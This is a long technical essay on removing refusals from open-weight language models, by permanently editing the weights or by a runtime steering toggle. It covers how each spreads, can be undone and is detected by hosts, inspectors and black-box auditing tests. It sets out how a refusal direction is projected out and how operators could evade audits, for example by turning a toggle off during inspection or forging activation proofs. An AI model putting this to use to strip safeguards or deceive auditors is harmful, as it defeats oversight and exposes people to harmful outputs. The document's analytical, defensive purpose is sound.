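The data are example texts that bring out the behaviour someone wants to measure. They contain no numbers from any model, so the same texts can help produce vector files for many models, including later ones. Withholding the texts is a weaker barrier than withholding the finished vector file, because researchers already publish collections of harmful requests for training and testing refusals. A person with the texts would still need to know how to use them and how to check that the result had not damaged the model.

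What a recipient still needs therefore depends on what changes hands:

| What changes hands | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|
| Edited checkpoint | An engine that can run it |
| Account with a hosted service | Nothing else |
| Engine with steering | The original checkpoint and a vector file |
| Vector file | The original checkpoint and an engine that can apply the file |
| Data for making a vector file | The original checkpoint, software that can record and alter activations, and the skill to use them |

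In this case, withholding the file mainly affected people without the skill or patience to make one, which could still be a large group. Editing weights also required expertise until a tool automated it, and 10a Labs then saw the monthly number of newly modified models almost quadruple. A published vector file would save users even more work than such a tool, since they would have nothing to produce.

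Some users might also prefer the toggle for a technical reason. In the note on his post, Goedecke relays antirez's argument that steering at run time can do less damage to a model's abilities, because the user can apply it only when needed. But a full toggle that removes the same direction everywhere does exactly as much damage as the equivalent edit. Any advantage must come from steering less strongly or less often. A checkpoint can also hold a weaker edit, but its user cannot turn that edit off for the next question. Neither antirez nor Goedecke gives measurements of the difference.

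### Sixteen gigabytes and half a megabyte

The files that people share also differ greatly in size. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up:

8,000,000,000 × 2 = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 GB

A vector file for a similar model might contain one direction for each layer. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this arrangement for models with 32 layers. If each direction has 4,096 numbers, stored at 4 bytes each, the file takes up:

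32 × 4,096 × 4 = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

The checkpoint is about 30,000 times as large as the vector file. Compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces it to 4 GB, which is still more than 7,000 times as large. Arditi and colleagues used a single direction for the whole model, and a file with just that direction would take up 16 KB.

File size affects where these files can be shared. Few sites will store thousands of 16 GB files for free, so rules about edited checkpoints can concentrate on a small number of large hosts. A half-megabyte vector file fits in an email, a chat message or a folder of program code. If all 3,471 originals in 10a Labs' census were models of 8 billion weights, storing them would take about 56 TB, while one vector file for each would take less than 2 GB in total.

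A host could therefore remove every edited checkpoint and still store the vector files that produce the same behaviour, perhaps in a project that it regards as ordinary code. The user also needs the developer's original checkpoint, which hosts have good reason to keep offering. Neither download would add to the counts of modified models.

The size difference applies to the files people usually share, but it is not inherent to the two methods. Someone who edits a model can publish only the changes to the weights, in a small file called an adapter, which the user combines with the original checkpoint. 10a Labs lists training such an adapter among the techniques for removing refusals. A host that looked only for complete edited checkpoints would also miss weight changes shared as adapters.

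Nobody appears to have published a count of runtime toggles comparable to the counts of edited models, and one would be hard to make. Download figures for an engine such as DwarfStar include people who never turn steering on and people who use steering only to get shorter answers. The post by antirez had about 90,000 views after 12 hours, which shows interest in the engine but not necessarily in removing refusals. A count of public vector files would miss private ones, including his. Downloads of original checkpoints do not help either, because people who plan to use a toggle download the same file as everyone else. The thousands of edited models on Hugging Face show that permanent edits are common, but not whether they are more common than runtime toggles.

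## What can be undone, and by whom

Whether a runtime change is easier to undo than a permanent edit depends on what "undo" means, and people can mean four things by it. An operator may want the model to start refusing again from the next request. Someone may want to return their own copy of the model to its original state. A person who has only an edited checkpoint may want to repair it. Someone who published a checkpoint or a vector file may want to take it back.

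### The next request

To restore the safeguards, an operator only has to switch off a run-time toggle, but has to load a different checkpoint if the weights were edited. Customers of a hosted service can't do either themselves.

The operator can also restore some refusals in a model that has lost them. The system prompt that Arditi and colleagues tried on Llama 2 prevented most of the altered model's harmful answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar effect from starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", in models that had lost their refusals through ordinary further training. Adding such text helps only if the operator wants the model to refuse.

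### What a projection destroys

The earlier example used the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Written as a matrix, the projection that removes it is:

P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

Multiplying P by (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4). Multiplying it by (8, 4) gives the same result, because the two lists differ by 5*r* and the projection removes every multiple of *r*. Nobody who sees only the result can tell which list it came from. The determinant of P, which measures how much the matrix stretches or shrinks areas, is 0.64 × 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.48 = 0, so the projection flattens the plane onto a line and no matrix can reverse it.

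The edit can turn different weight matrices into the same one. For example, [[5, 0], [0, 1]] and [[8, 0], [4, 1]] both become [[3.2, −0.48], [−2.4, 0.36]]. The edited matrix still shows which direction was removed, because neither column has any component in that direction, but it doesn't show how large those components were before the edit. A run-time toggle destroys the same information in the activations, but it leaves the weights intact, and the engine uses them to compute new activations for the next request.

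A full edit of Llama 3 8B removes one number for each column of the edited matrices and one for each token in the vocabulary. These total about 718,000, less than 0.01% of the number of weights in the model. An editor who saved them, in a file of about 1.4 MB, could later restore the original model, apart from rounding errors.

Some edits remove only part of the refusal direction, and these can be reversed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives the formula, with a strength *a* between 0 and 1:

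W' = W − a·r(rᵀW)

The determinant of this operation is 1 − a, which is zero only for a full edit. With a = 0.5, the column (5, 0) becomes (4.1, −1.2) and contains 1.5 of the refusal direction instead of 3. Doubling that component restores the column. Someone reversing the edit in a real model would need to know the direction and the strength, which can differ from layer to layer.

### Getting the original back

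Most people with an edited checkpoint don't need to reverse the edit, because they can download the original. Even if the developer has withdrawn it, someone else may have kept a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites such copies as a reason developers cannot recall a dangerous model, but the copies also preserve the version that still has its refusals.

Downloading the original model is less useful to someone who doesn't know which model was edited, or who wants to keep changes made after the edit. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 547 models made by merging, which combines the weights of several models. Going back to one of the source models would restore its refusals but lose whatever the others contributed.

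A patch made from the original may help here. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compute one with a formula that closely resembles the edit:

ΔW = λ·v(vᵀW)

Here *W* is a matrix from the original model, *v* is a safety direction and λ sets the strength. If *v* is the direction that an editor removed and λ is 1, adding the patch to the edited matrix restores exactly what the edit removed. A later owner could apply the patch and keep any training done since the edit.

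Unlike this ideal case, Han and Takahashi's tests mostly used a lower strength and a separate direction for each layer, and most of their models had lost safety through ordinary training. Across eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B, the average score for resisting harmful requests rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the official chat model's 55.8. But three of the eight got worse on an average that also covered cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability. Among the larger models tested, those deliberately stripped of refusals tended to improve less. The three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, so the exact scores are uncertain.

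The person applying the patch needs only a small file, but someone else must have made it from the original model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a related repair that also takes its refusal direction from the original model. Han and Takahashi warn that people could misuse such patches to weaken refusals, and recommend controlling their release.

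### Repair without the original

Someone without the original weights cannot undo a full edit by amplifying the refusal direction, because the edited matrices contain none of it to amplify.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) edited models' weights to push them towards refusal. They tested this on four models that their makers had trained not to refuse. These models showed too little sign of refusal to measure, so they first used a system prompt telling the models to refuse, estimated a refusal direction from the resulting activations, and then removed the prompt. The share of safe answers to 550 harmful requests rose from 23.5% to 46.0% in the weakest case and from 65.8% to 100% in the best. When they estimated the direction without the prompt, three of the four models became less safe than before.

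One well-known family of jailbreak prompts still worked on the repaired models between 44% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. These models had been altered by training, so the results are only indirect evidence about repairing a model edited by projection.

### Refusals return but the edit stays

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, published by researchers at Brunel University of London in August 2026, tested what further training does to edited weights. The researchers suppressed refusals in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using the full edit on three Llama models and a partial one on the other two. They then trained copies of each edited model in two ways, neither intended to restore refusals.

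In supervised training, the models learned to imitate the answers in 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of these answers, or roughly 260, were refusals. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, and a second model scored them, giving harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

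| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |

The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table does not show that one method is generally better at restoring refusals. A likely reason for the gap is that OpenOrca contained refusals for the models to copy, while reinforcement learning only scored the models' own responses. The researchers also edited the same models to give shorter answers, and OpenOrca contained little that would counteract this edit. After supervised training, the edit kept its full effect in three models but lost most of it in the other two, so the content of the data is probably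 not the whole explanation.

The paper's subtitle describes the result as "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal". Training restored refusals, but in every run it put back at most 0.79% of what the edit had removed. That maximum came from SOLAR, which had recovered all its refusals.

In the toy matrix, the edit removed 3 units of the refusal direction from one column and 0.8 from the other, so reversing it would require adding them back in about that proportion. Training changed the weights along the refusal direction, but in the fully edited models the pattern of changes was almost unrelated to what the edit had removed. In the toy matrix, this would be like adding −0.08 to the first column and 0.3 to the second. The recovered refusals must depend on something else in the model, which the researchers did not identify. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls these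 refusals. If so, an old vector file would not suppress them, but nobody has tested this.

### Building on an edited model by accident

A firm might download an edited checkpoint with an ordinary name and train it to answer customers' questions. If the firm's data contain no refusals, the model may well keep complying with harmful requests. If the data contain a few refusals, the model may refuse often enough to pass a quick check. After training on OpenOrca, the edited models refused 61% of the harmful requests on average, while unedited models with the same training refused 94%.

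The firm could not determine how the model would behave by looking for the edit in its weights, since SOLAR refused as often as it had before the edit, even though the edit was almost intact. The Brunel researchers therefore recommend testing a model's behaviour again after further training.

If the firm finds the problem, it can train the model to refuse, perhaps with few examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 examples restored refusals in models that had lost them through training on 5,000 harmless ones. Those models had never had a refusal direction projected out of their weights, however, so a model edited that way might need more.

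The repair may also be fragile. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained safe behaviour back into an edited Llama 3 8B, then trained it further on only harmless data. One repaired version went from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is less safe, and the other three also lost their safety. The official Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.12. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the repair was a small addition to the edited weights and that later training overrode it. A firm that repairs an edited model and then adapts it may therefore lose the refusals again, and would have a better chance of keeping them if it started from the original model.

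### Taking back a published file

Neither a model's developer nor someone who edits its weights can recall a checkpoint that others have downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that there is no central point from which to see how people use or redistribute released weights.

Deleting the first copy of a model does little if others have already converted and republished it. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere but does not say how many. Hosts can still make models harder to find. However, Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

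Once distributed, a vector file is no easier to recall than edited weights. An engine's developer can drop steering from the next version, but people can keep using the old one. The vector file that antirez made needs no recall because it is private. Similarly, a company that sells access to an edited model without releasing the checkpoint can withdraw it from every customer by closing the service.

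### Whether an off switch makes the toggle milder

Being able to restore refusals at once is useful to a responsible operator. A security company could suppress them for one authorised test and turn them back on for everything else. If a customer misused the service, the company could restore refusals for everyone without replacing a checkpoint on each machine.

An operator could also use this switch to deceive an inspector. It could turn the switch off before an inspection, show the developer's unaltered checkpoint refusing harmful requests, and turn the switch back on afterwards. An operator with an edited checkpoint could swap in the original for the visit, but would need a second large file and time to reload the model. The run-time change is therefore easier to conceal, unless the inspector can examine the engine and its settings over time.

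Being able to switch off a run-time change therefore makes it less harmful only if the operator is willing to do so. It doesn't protect against someone who wants harmful answers, and most of the concern about removed safeguards is about such people.

### Whether lasting longer makes the edit worse

An edit can spread to models made by people who never wanted it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees of models on Hugging Face, including one for an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, five made by further training and 13 by compression. If someone had edited the parent before others built on it, all 18 would have started from the edited weights.

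How much of the edit's effect a descendant model inherits depends on what its maker does. The Brunel study shows that further training can leave the effect intact or remove it, but the study did not test compression. A merged model can inherit the risk from any of its parents. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite earlier work in which unsafe models contaminated merged ones unless the merging process explicitly included safety. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that careless merging can pass on or amplify weaknesses.

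A vector file affects a model only when someone deliberately applies it, and it may stop working when the model changes. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of official chat models with those of related models, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Llama 3.2 1B family, the values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. If an activation vector points along the related model's own refusal direction, projecting out the official model's direction removes a share of it equal to the square of this value, or about 3% at 0.18 and 96% at 0.98.

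*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted during ordinary training in three models, most sharply near the start. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a refusal direction taken from a model before its chat training had only a limited effect on the model after that training.

Despite these results, an old vector file can still work after a model is updated. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested refusal vectors after further training and found that they still worked in four model families, with every training method except one that amplified the refusal direction during training. Testing the effect directly gives better evidence than measuring how far the direction has moved, especially since several directions can influence refusal. If a file does fail, someone with the necessary skill can make another for the new version.

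An edit does not carry over to the developer's next release, so someone has to edit that model too. A vector file that still works can suppress refusals in many derivatives without anyone editing each one. The permanent edit is worse for people who build on a model without knowing its history, but its persistence makes little difference to someone who deliberately removes refusals and can repeat the work.

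| What someone wants to undo | Permanent edit | Runtime toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusals, from the next request | The operator must load another checkpoint; added text may bring back some refusals | The operator can change a setting |
| Changes to one's own copy | The owner can usually download the original; a full edit cannot be reversed from the edited weights alone | The checkpoint needs no restoring |
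| An edit, without access to the original | The owner can try further training or a new edit, with uneven and possibly short-lived results | The problem does not arise, because the checkpoint is unchanged |
| Publication | The publisher cannot recall copies that others hold | The publisher cannot recall vector files or engines that others hold |

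## What can be detected, and from where

People trying to detect a missing safeguard have access to different evidence. A host can see the model's files. An inspector with access to a company's servers can also see the running software, while a customer can see only the model's answers. If someone runs a model on a laptop with no internet connection, nobody else can see any of this.

### The checkpoint file

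The quickest way to test a file is to compute its checksum, a short string derived from all of the file's bytes. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so a host or user who knows the checksum of the developer's release can confirm that a copy is identical to it.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes the checksum. About two-thirds of the repositories in 10a Labs' census held compressed or converted copies. A developer could publish a checksum for each format it releases, but anyone can make another compressed version.

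Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, computed checksums for all the weights and settings of two original models and their edited versions. One edited model came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the form a model expects. The template garbled the model's instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and ran the model again with the correct template. The other edited model's template also differed from the original but produced exactly the same text, and neither difference was related to refusals.

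An investigator who has the original can learn more by subtracting the edited weights from it. For the toy matrix used earlier, the difference is:

W − W' = [[5, 0], [0, 1]] − [[3.2, −0.48], [−2.4, 0.36]] = [[1.8, 0.48], [2.4, 0.64]]

The columns of the result are (1.8, 2.4) and (0.48, 0.64), which are 3 and 0.8 times the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one list has rank 1. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an arbitrary change could involve 16.8 million unrelated numbers, but an edit of this kind needs only 8,192, with 4,096 for the direction and 4,096 for the amounts. The same direction appears in every matrix the editor changed.

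A low-rank change to the weights does not by itself prove that someone removed refusals. Adapters also make low-rank changes, and an editor can project out a direction that controls something else, such as the length of answers. The investigator would still have to compare the removed direction with the original model's refusal direction, or test how the edited model behaves.

Compression makes the pattern less exact. Rounding the edited toy matrix to the nearest half gives [[3, −0.5], [−2.5, 0.5]], and subtracting this rounded matrix from the original gives [[2, 0.5], [2.5, 0.5]]. The columns are no longer multiples of one list, although they still point in similar directions.

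In a large matrix, the edit should be easier to separate from the rounding. For example, suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, with random entries of typical size 1 and rounding errors of typical size 0.1. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, the errors come to about 410 and the edit to 64. But the edit lies in a single direction, while the errors are spread over all directions and reach only about 13 in any one, so the edit stands out. Real weights are not random, so a host would need to test the method on real checkpoints before relying on it.

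Further training changes the weights in many other directions, but the Brunel study found that it leaves the edit almost intact, so a comparison with the original weights could still reveal it. A host that relied on this comparison alone would also flag models that had regained their refusals. The comparison can also miss models that lost their refusals through training on harmful examples, because that training need not leave the pattern of a projection.

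When safeguards are switched off at run time, the checkpoint still passes every test. Its checksum matches the original's, and subtracting the original weights from its own gives only zeros. A host that also stores the vector file used to make the change could compare the directions in that file with the model's refusal direction. A poor match would not show that the file is harmless, so the host would also have to test how it affects the model.

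### The running machine

An inspector with full access to a machine can read the engine's settings, list the add-ons it has loaded and search for vector files. This is enough if the operator has used an ordinary engine normally. But an operator who wants to hide a toggle can build it into the engine's code, where it won't appear in the settings, so the inspector also has to compare the running program with a trusted version.

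An inspector who knows the refusal direction can also record the model's activations and calculate how much of that direction they contain. If the amount is zero for every token and every layer, either edited weights or a run-time change is removing it. If the checksum shows that the weights are unchanged, the zeros point to a run-time change. Run-time changes that add a vector or act only on some requests do not produce zeros everywhere. To find those, the inspector can run the same text through the model on a trusted machine and compare the activations.

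In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained seven models of 7 to 70 billion weights to detect when they were being steered. The best result was 95.5% detection on concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms. Detection of unfamiliar kinds of steering vector depended on how closely they resembled those used in training. A company could use such a model to notice an intruder's changes, but an operator who wants to suppress refusals can choose a model without this training.

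All of these checks miss a toggle that the operator has switched off for the inspection.

### Only the answers

A customer can send harmful requests to a service and count the refusals. If the original model refuses 95 of 100 and the service refuses 10, the customer has good evidence that the service lacks the model's usual safeguards. The count does not reveal the cause, which could be a permanent edit, a run-time toggle, further training or a hidden system prompt. The test also covers only the customer's own account, and the operator may have turned on a toggle only for other accounts.

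Other tests ask more broadly whether a service runs the model it names. They were designed mainly to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper or more heavily compressed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare repeated answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where the text matches. It then calculates a distance:

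distance = (average match between two trusted answers) + (average match between two service answers) − 2 × (average match between a trusted answer and a service answer)

If two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also match at 12, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models it would be close to 0. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly compares the trusted model with itself and sets the alarm at a level that only 5% of those comparisons exceed.

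The test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4% chance of catching a compressed or watermarked model, using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. In summer 2024, they applied a stricter version to 31 commercial services running Llama models and flagged 11 of them, for less than $1 per audit. The auditor does not need the operator's cooperation, but does need the original weights or trusted samples from them.

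The test might detect a toggle even without harmful prompts. When Gao and colleagues trained a model lightly on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time using only passages from Wikipedia. Removing the refusal direction also slightly changes answers to harmless requests. But a positive result would not show whether the cause was a toggle, compression or a mistake in the service's settings.

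*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor generates more answers, typically 100, by running a trusted model locally, and scores every answer based on how predictable its words are to that model. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.37. If the service runs the same model, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

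One of their experiments added a hidden system prompt that made the model comply with harmful requests. Like a toggle, this leaves the weights unchanged. Their test detected this and the other changes they tried more often than two alternative tests did with the same number of requests. A toggle should be easiest to detect with harmful prompts, because the local answers would mostly be short, predictable refusals and the service's answers would probably rank near 1.

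The need for harmful prompts makes an audit easier to evade. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts so that a dishonest operator cannot recognise the audit and send those requests to the original model, but an auditor who sends many harmful requests from a new account is easier to recognise. An operator that suppresses refusals only for approved customers would not need to recognise the audit.

### False alarms from honest services

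Honest operators also run the same model with different randomness settings, penalties for repeated words and system prompts, often without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these differences. The auditor measures how improbable each answer is under a trusted copy of the model, finds the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain highly improbable. The alarm threshold comes from running the trusted model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

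Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, 200 requests exposed the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated to accept the same honest configurations, never caught the substitution in the two settings where they were compared.

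This tolerance can make the test miss changes. In one setting, *API-TAIL* caught an older Qwen model 69% of the time when its answers came from an independent provider, and 0% when they came from the developer's own platform. A toggle could also be hard to catch, because it mainly changes answers that the model would otherwise refuse, and the test uses everyday conversations, code and mathematics. The test also has to accept system prompts as honest, and these can change how often a model refuses.

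Tests that identify a model may miss a toggle for a similar reason. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time, but a small change in the same model's randomness only 8% of the time. Ignoring small changes is desirable if the aim is to catch substitutions. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. However, removing refusals leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. A service with a toggle could therefore pass as the model it names, because it runs that model's checkpoint.

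### Verifying the computation

A cooperating operator can provide evidence about the computation itself. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final activations once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte proof. The verifier runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers, accepting up to 38 mismatches in their magnitudes.

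Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 mismatches. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model produced mismatches in nearly all 128 numbers. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms or missed changes in their experiments, but they warn that slight further training and small prompt changes are much harder to detect. They did not test a toggle. A full toggle acts on every layer but removes only one direction, and its effect on the largest activations might be small for ordinary text.

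An operator could also cheat by generating an answer with the toggle on, running the finished text through the model again with the toggle off, and submitting the activations from the second run. The proof would pass, because it shows only that the original model produces those activations when it reads that text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in general terms and adds that it matters less for operators that use a cheaper model to save money, since they would still have to run the expensive one.

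This reassurance does not apply to an operator using a toggle, who is not trying to save money and already has the right checkpoint loaded. Processing finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, so the second pass would add only about a fifth to a third to the computing time. An operator with a permanent edit would have to keep the original model loaded as well, or switch between the two.

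Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the operator chose each token. An engine's random choices come from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers that follow. If the verifier knows the seed, it can repeat the choices. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a score of 3 and "Sure" a score of 1. Suppose the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to the second:

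"Sorry": 3 + 0.2 = 3.2

"Sure": 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

The original model must choose "Sorry", because its total is 3.2 and the total for "Sure" is 1.9. If a toggle lowers the own score of "Sorry" to 0, its total falls to 0.2 and the service answers "Sure". The verifier records a gap of 3.2 − 1.9 = 1.3 between the token it expected and the one it received. It averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too large.

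In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the operator was honest. The method distinguished models compressed to four bits from those served honestly almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. The tests did not include toggles. The method should detect a toggle quickly on requests that the original model refuses, because the first words would differ, but it might need far more text on ordinary requests.

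The operator has to disclose how its engine picks tokens and let customers set the seed. Without a shared seed, a customer can still request answers with no randomness and check that each token has the highest score. But a dishonest operator could switch off the run-time change only for those requests.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, does not need the seed. The operator sends a compressed record of its activations, and two tokens are enough to detect four-bit compression of the model. But it has the same weakness as TOPLOC, since the operator can compute the expected activations after generating the answer. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that the operator performed the whole computation correctly, but Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B.

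### Numerical noise

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the same processor can change its order when it is handling more requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without any deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

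A verifier must allow for differences between honest operators' machines to avoid false accusations, but will then miss small changes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues' standard score could detect a slight increase in randomness when the verifier used the same equipment as the operator, but not when they combined results from two types of processor. A toggle that changes most refusals would be detectable despite these differences if the auditor sent harmful requests, but a weak toggle tested on ordinary text might not be.

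Ordinary differences in software can also look like tampering. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Three differed noticeably from the trusted version, and two of those used an older chat template, which probably explained much of the difference. The researchers treat high scores as evidence that a service runs the model differently, not that it runs it badly.

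### A model running offline

Outsiders cannot remotely test a model on a private computer, and a host's download records do not show what anyone does with a file. They can learn more only if they obtain the machine, its files or text that the user has shared.

### Side effects on ordinary tasks

Removing refusals can affect answers unrelated to harm, and in principle these side effects could help an observer detect the change. Fafuła tested for such effects with 21,600 investment decisions from four models, an original and an edited version from each of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. In the role of a fund's research director, each model predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. The test covered 18 weeks, with five answers per stock each week. Both versions of a model received the same analysts' reports and instructions.

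The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Even so, the edited models predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

The market rose during the test, but that alone cannot explain why two models that read the same evidence differed. In both families, the edited version was also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. None of the models beat the market. Fafuła planned the optimism comparison in advance and confirmed the difference, but the findings about length and wording came from exploring the data.

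The study covers only one task in Polish, and the same person edited both models with a method that is not fully public. The edits may have included more than a projection, and another editor's models could behave differently.

If the edits were full projections, a runtime toggle that removed the same direction everywhere would produce the same activations and therefore the same optimism. Nobody has repeated the investment test with a toggle, but Siu and colleagues found that a runtime projection changed moral judgements and other behaviour in smaller models, even though they had excluded directions that strongly altered the models' predictions on harmless instructions. A toggle that acts only on harmful requests should not affect investment decisions, because it would be off when the model makes them.

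Detecting edited models by their side effects would be slow. An auditor would need roughly 260 independent decisions from each version of a model to reliably detect a shift of 12 percentage points, and more if the answers are related, as they were in this study. The auditor would also have to know how the original model behaves on the same task. Confidence rose in one model family and fell in the other, so no single change in tone identifies an edited model.

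### Safeguards lost by accident

A model can also lose some of its safeguards by accident. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering meant to stop needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models and adjusted each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. They then tested the models on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The table gives safety scores out of 100, and the scores after steering are shown as ranges across the five methods.

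| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | With jailbreaks, before | With jailbreaks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 87–98 | 55 | 25–36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 85–93 | 60 | 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 87–96 | 92 | 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44–50 |

Steering usually had little effect on how models responded to plain harmful requests, but every method made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its activations resemble those of a harmless one, and that steering then pushes the model towards answering. A company that tested only plain requests could therefore wrongly conclude that its safeguards were intact.

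Even defensive training can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Steering Awareness*, models trained to detect steering also answered harmful requests more often, by up to 22 percentage points on one test.

Weaker safeguards therefore do not prove that an operator meant to remove them, but the pattern of failures gives some indication. A model that still refuses direct harmful requests but is easier to jailbreak may have been changed to reduce needless refusals. That explanation is less likely for a model that answers nearly every harmful request, though further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. To establish intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the operator's records or its advertising for the service.

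| What the observer can examine | Permanent edit | Runtime toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint file | A checksum reveals that something changed; comparison with the original can reveal a projection, less clearly after compression or training | Every check passes, because the file is unchanged |
| Running machine | The loaded checkpoint differs from the original | Settings, add-ons, engine code or activations can reveal it while it is on |
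| Answers only | Missing refusals or unusual answers can reveal a change, but not its cause | The same, if the toggle is on for that account and those requests |
| Answers and a record of activations | Can reveal the edit, unless the operator also runs the original model | May reveal the toggle, unless the operator reprocesses the text with it off |
| Answers and a shared random seed | Can reveal the edit, most easily on harmful requests | Can reveal the toggle in the same way, while it is on |
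| Nothing, because the model runs offline | No detection without the machine, its files or shared text | No detection without the machine, its files or shared text |

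## Tracing a file to its source and a misuse to a person

Finding that a model no longer refuses harmful requests doesn't show where it came from, who changed it or who used it. Investigators can usually learn more about a file than about its users, so it makes sense to start with the file.

### What publishers declare

People who publish a model on Hugging Face can name the parent model it was made from, but this information is often missing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models on the site, with download records up to August 2025. The researchers hired annotators to record details such as the parent model for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, because the site's data often lacked them. When crediting downloads to parent models, they counted only the first parent listed, so a merged model's other parents got no credit.

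A publisher can also hide a model's origin. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, describe an erotic role-play service that renamed two public models. They believe the service did so to conceal where the models came from.

A runtime toggle leaves the declared lineage correct, because the checkpoint is still the developer's. There is no reason for its page to list a vector file that someone else applies to it.

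### Lineage tests that need only answers

When the declaration is missing or doubtful, an investigator can test whether one model derives from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same short, random prompts. The test avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", and compares only the first token of each answer. It measures similarity as the share of prompts on which these tokens match.

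No fixed level of similarity proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on some prompts. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect model agrees with several control models that are not its ancestors. The suspected parent has to match it significantly more often than every control does. For each control, the test calculates:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

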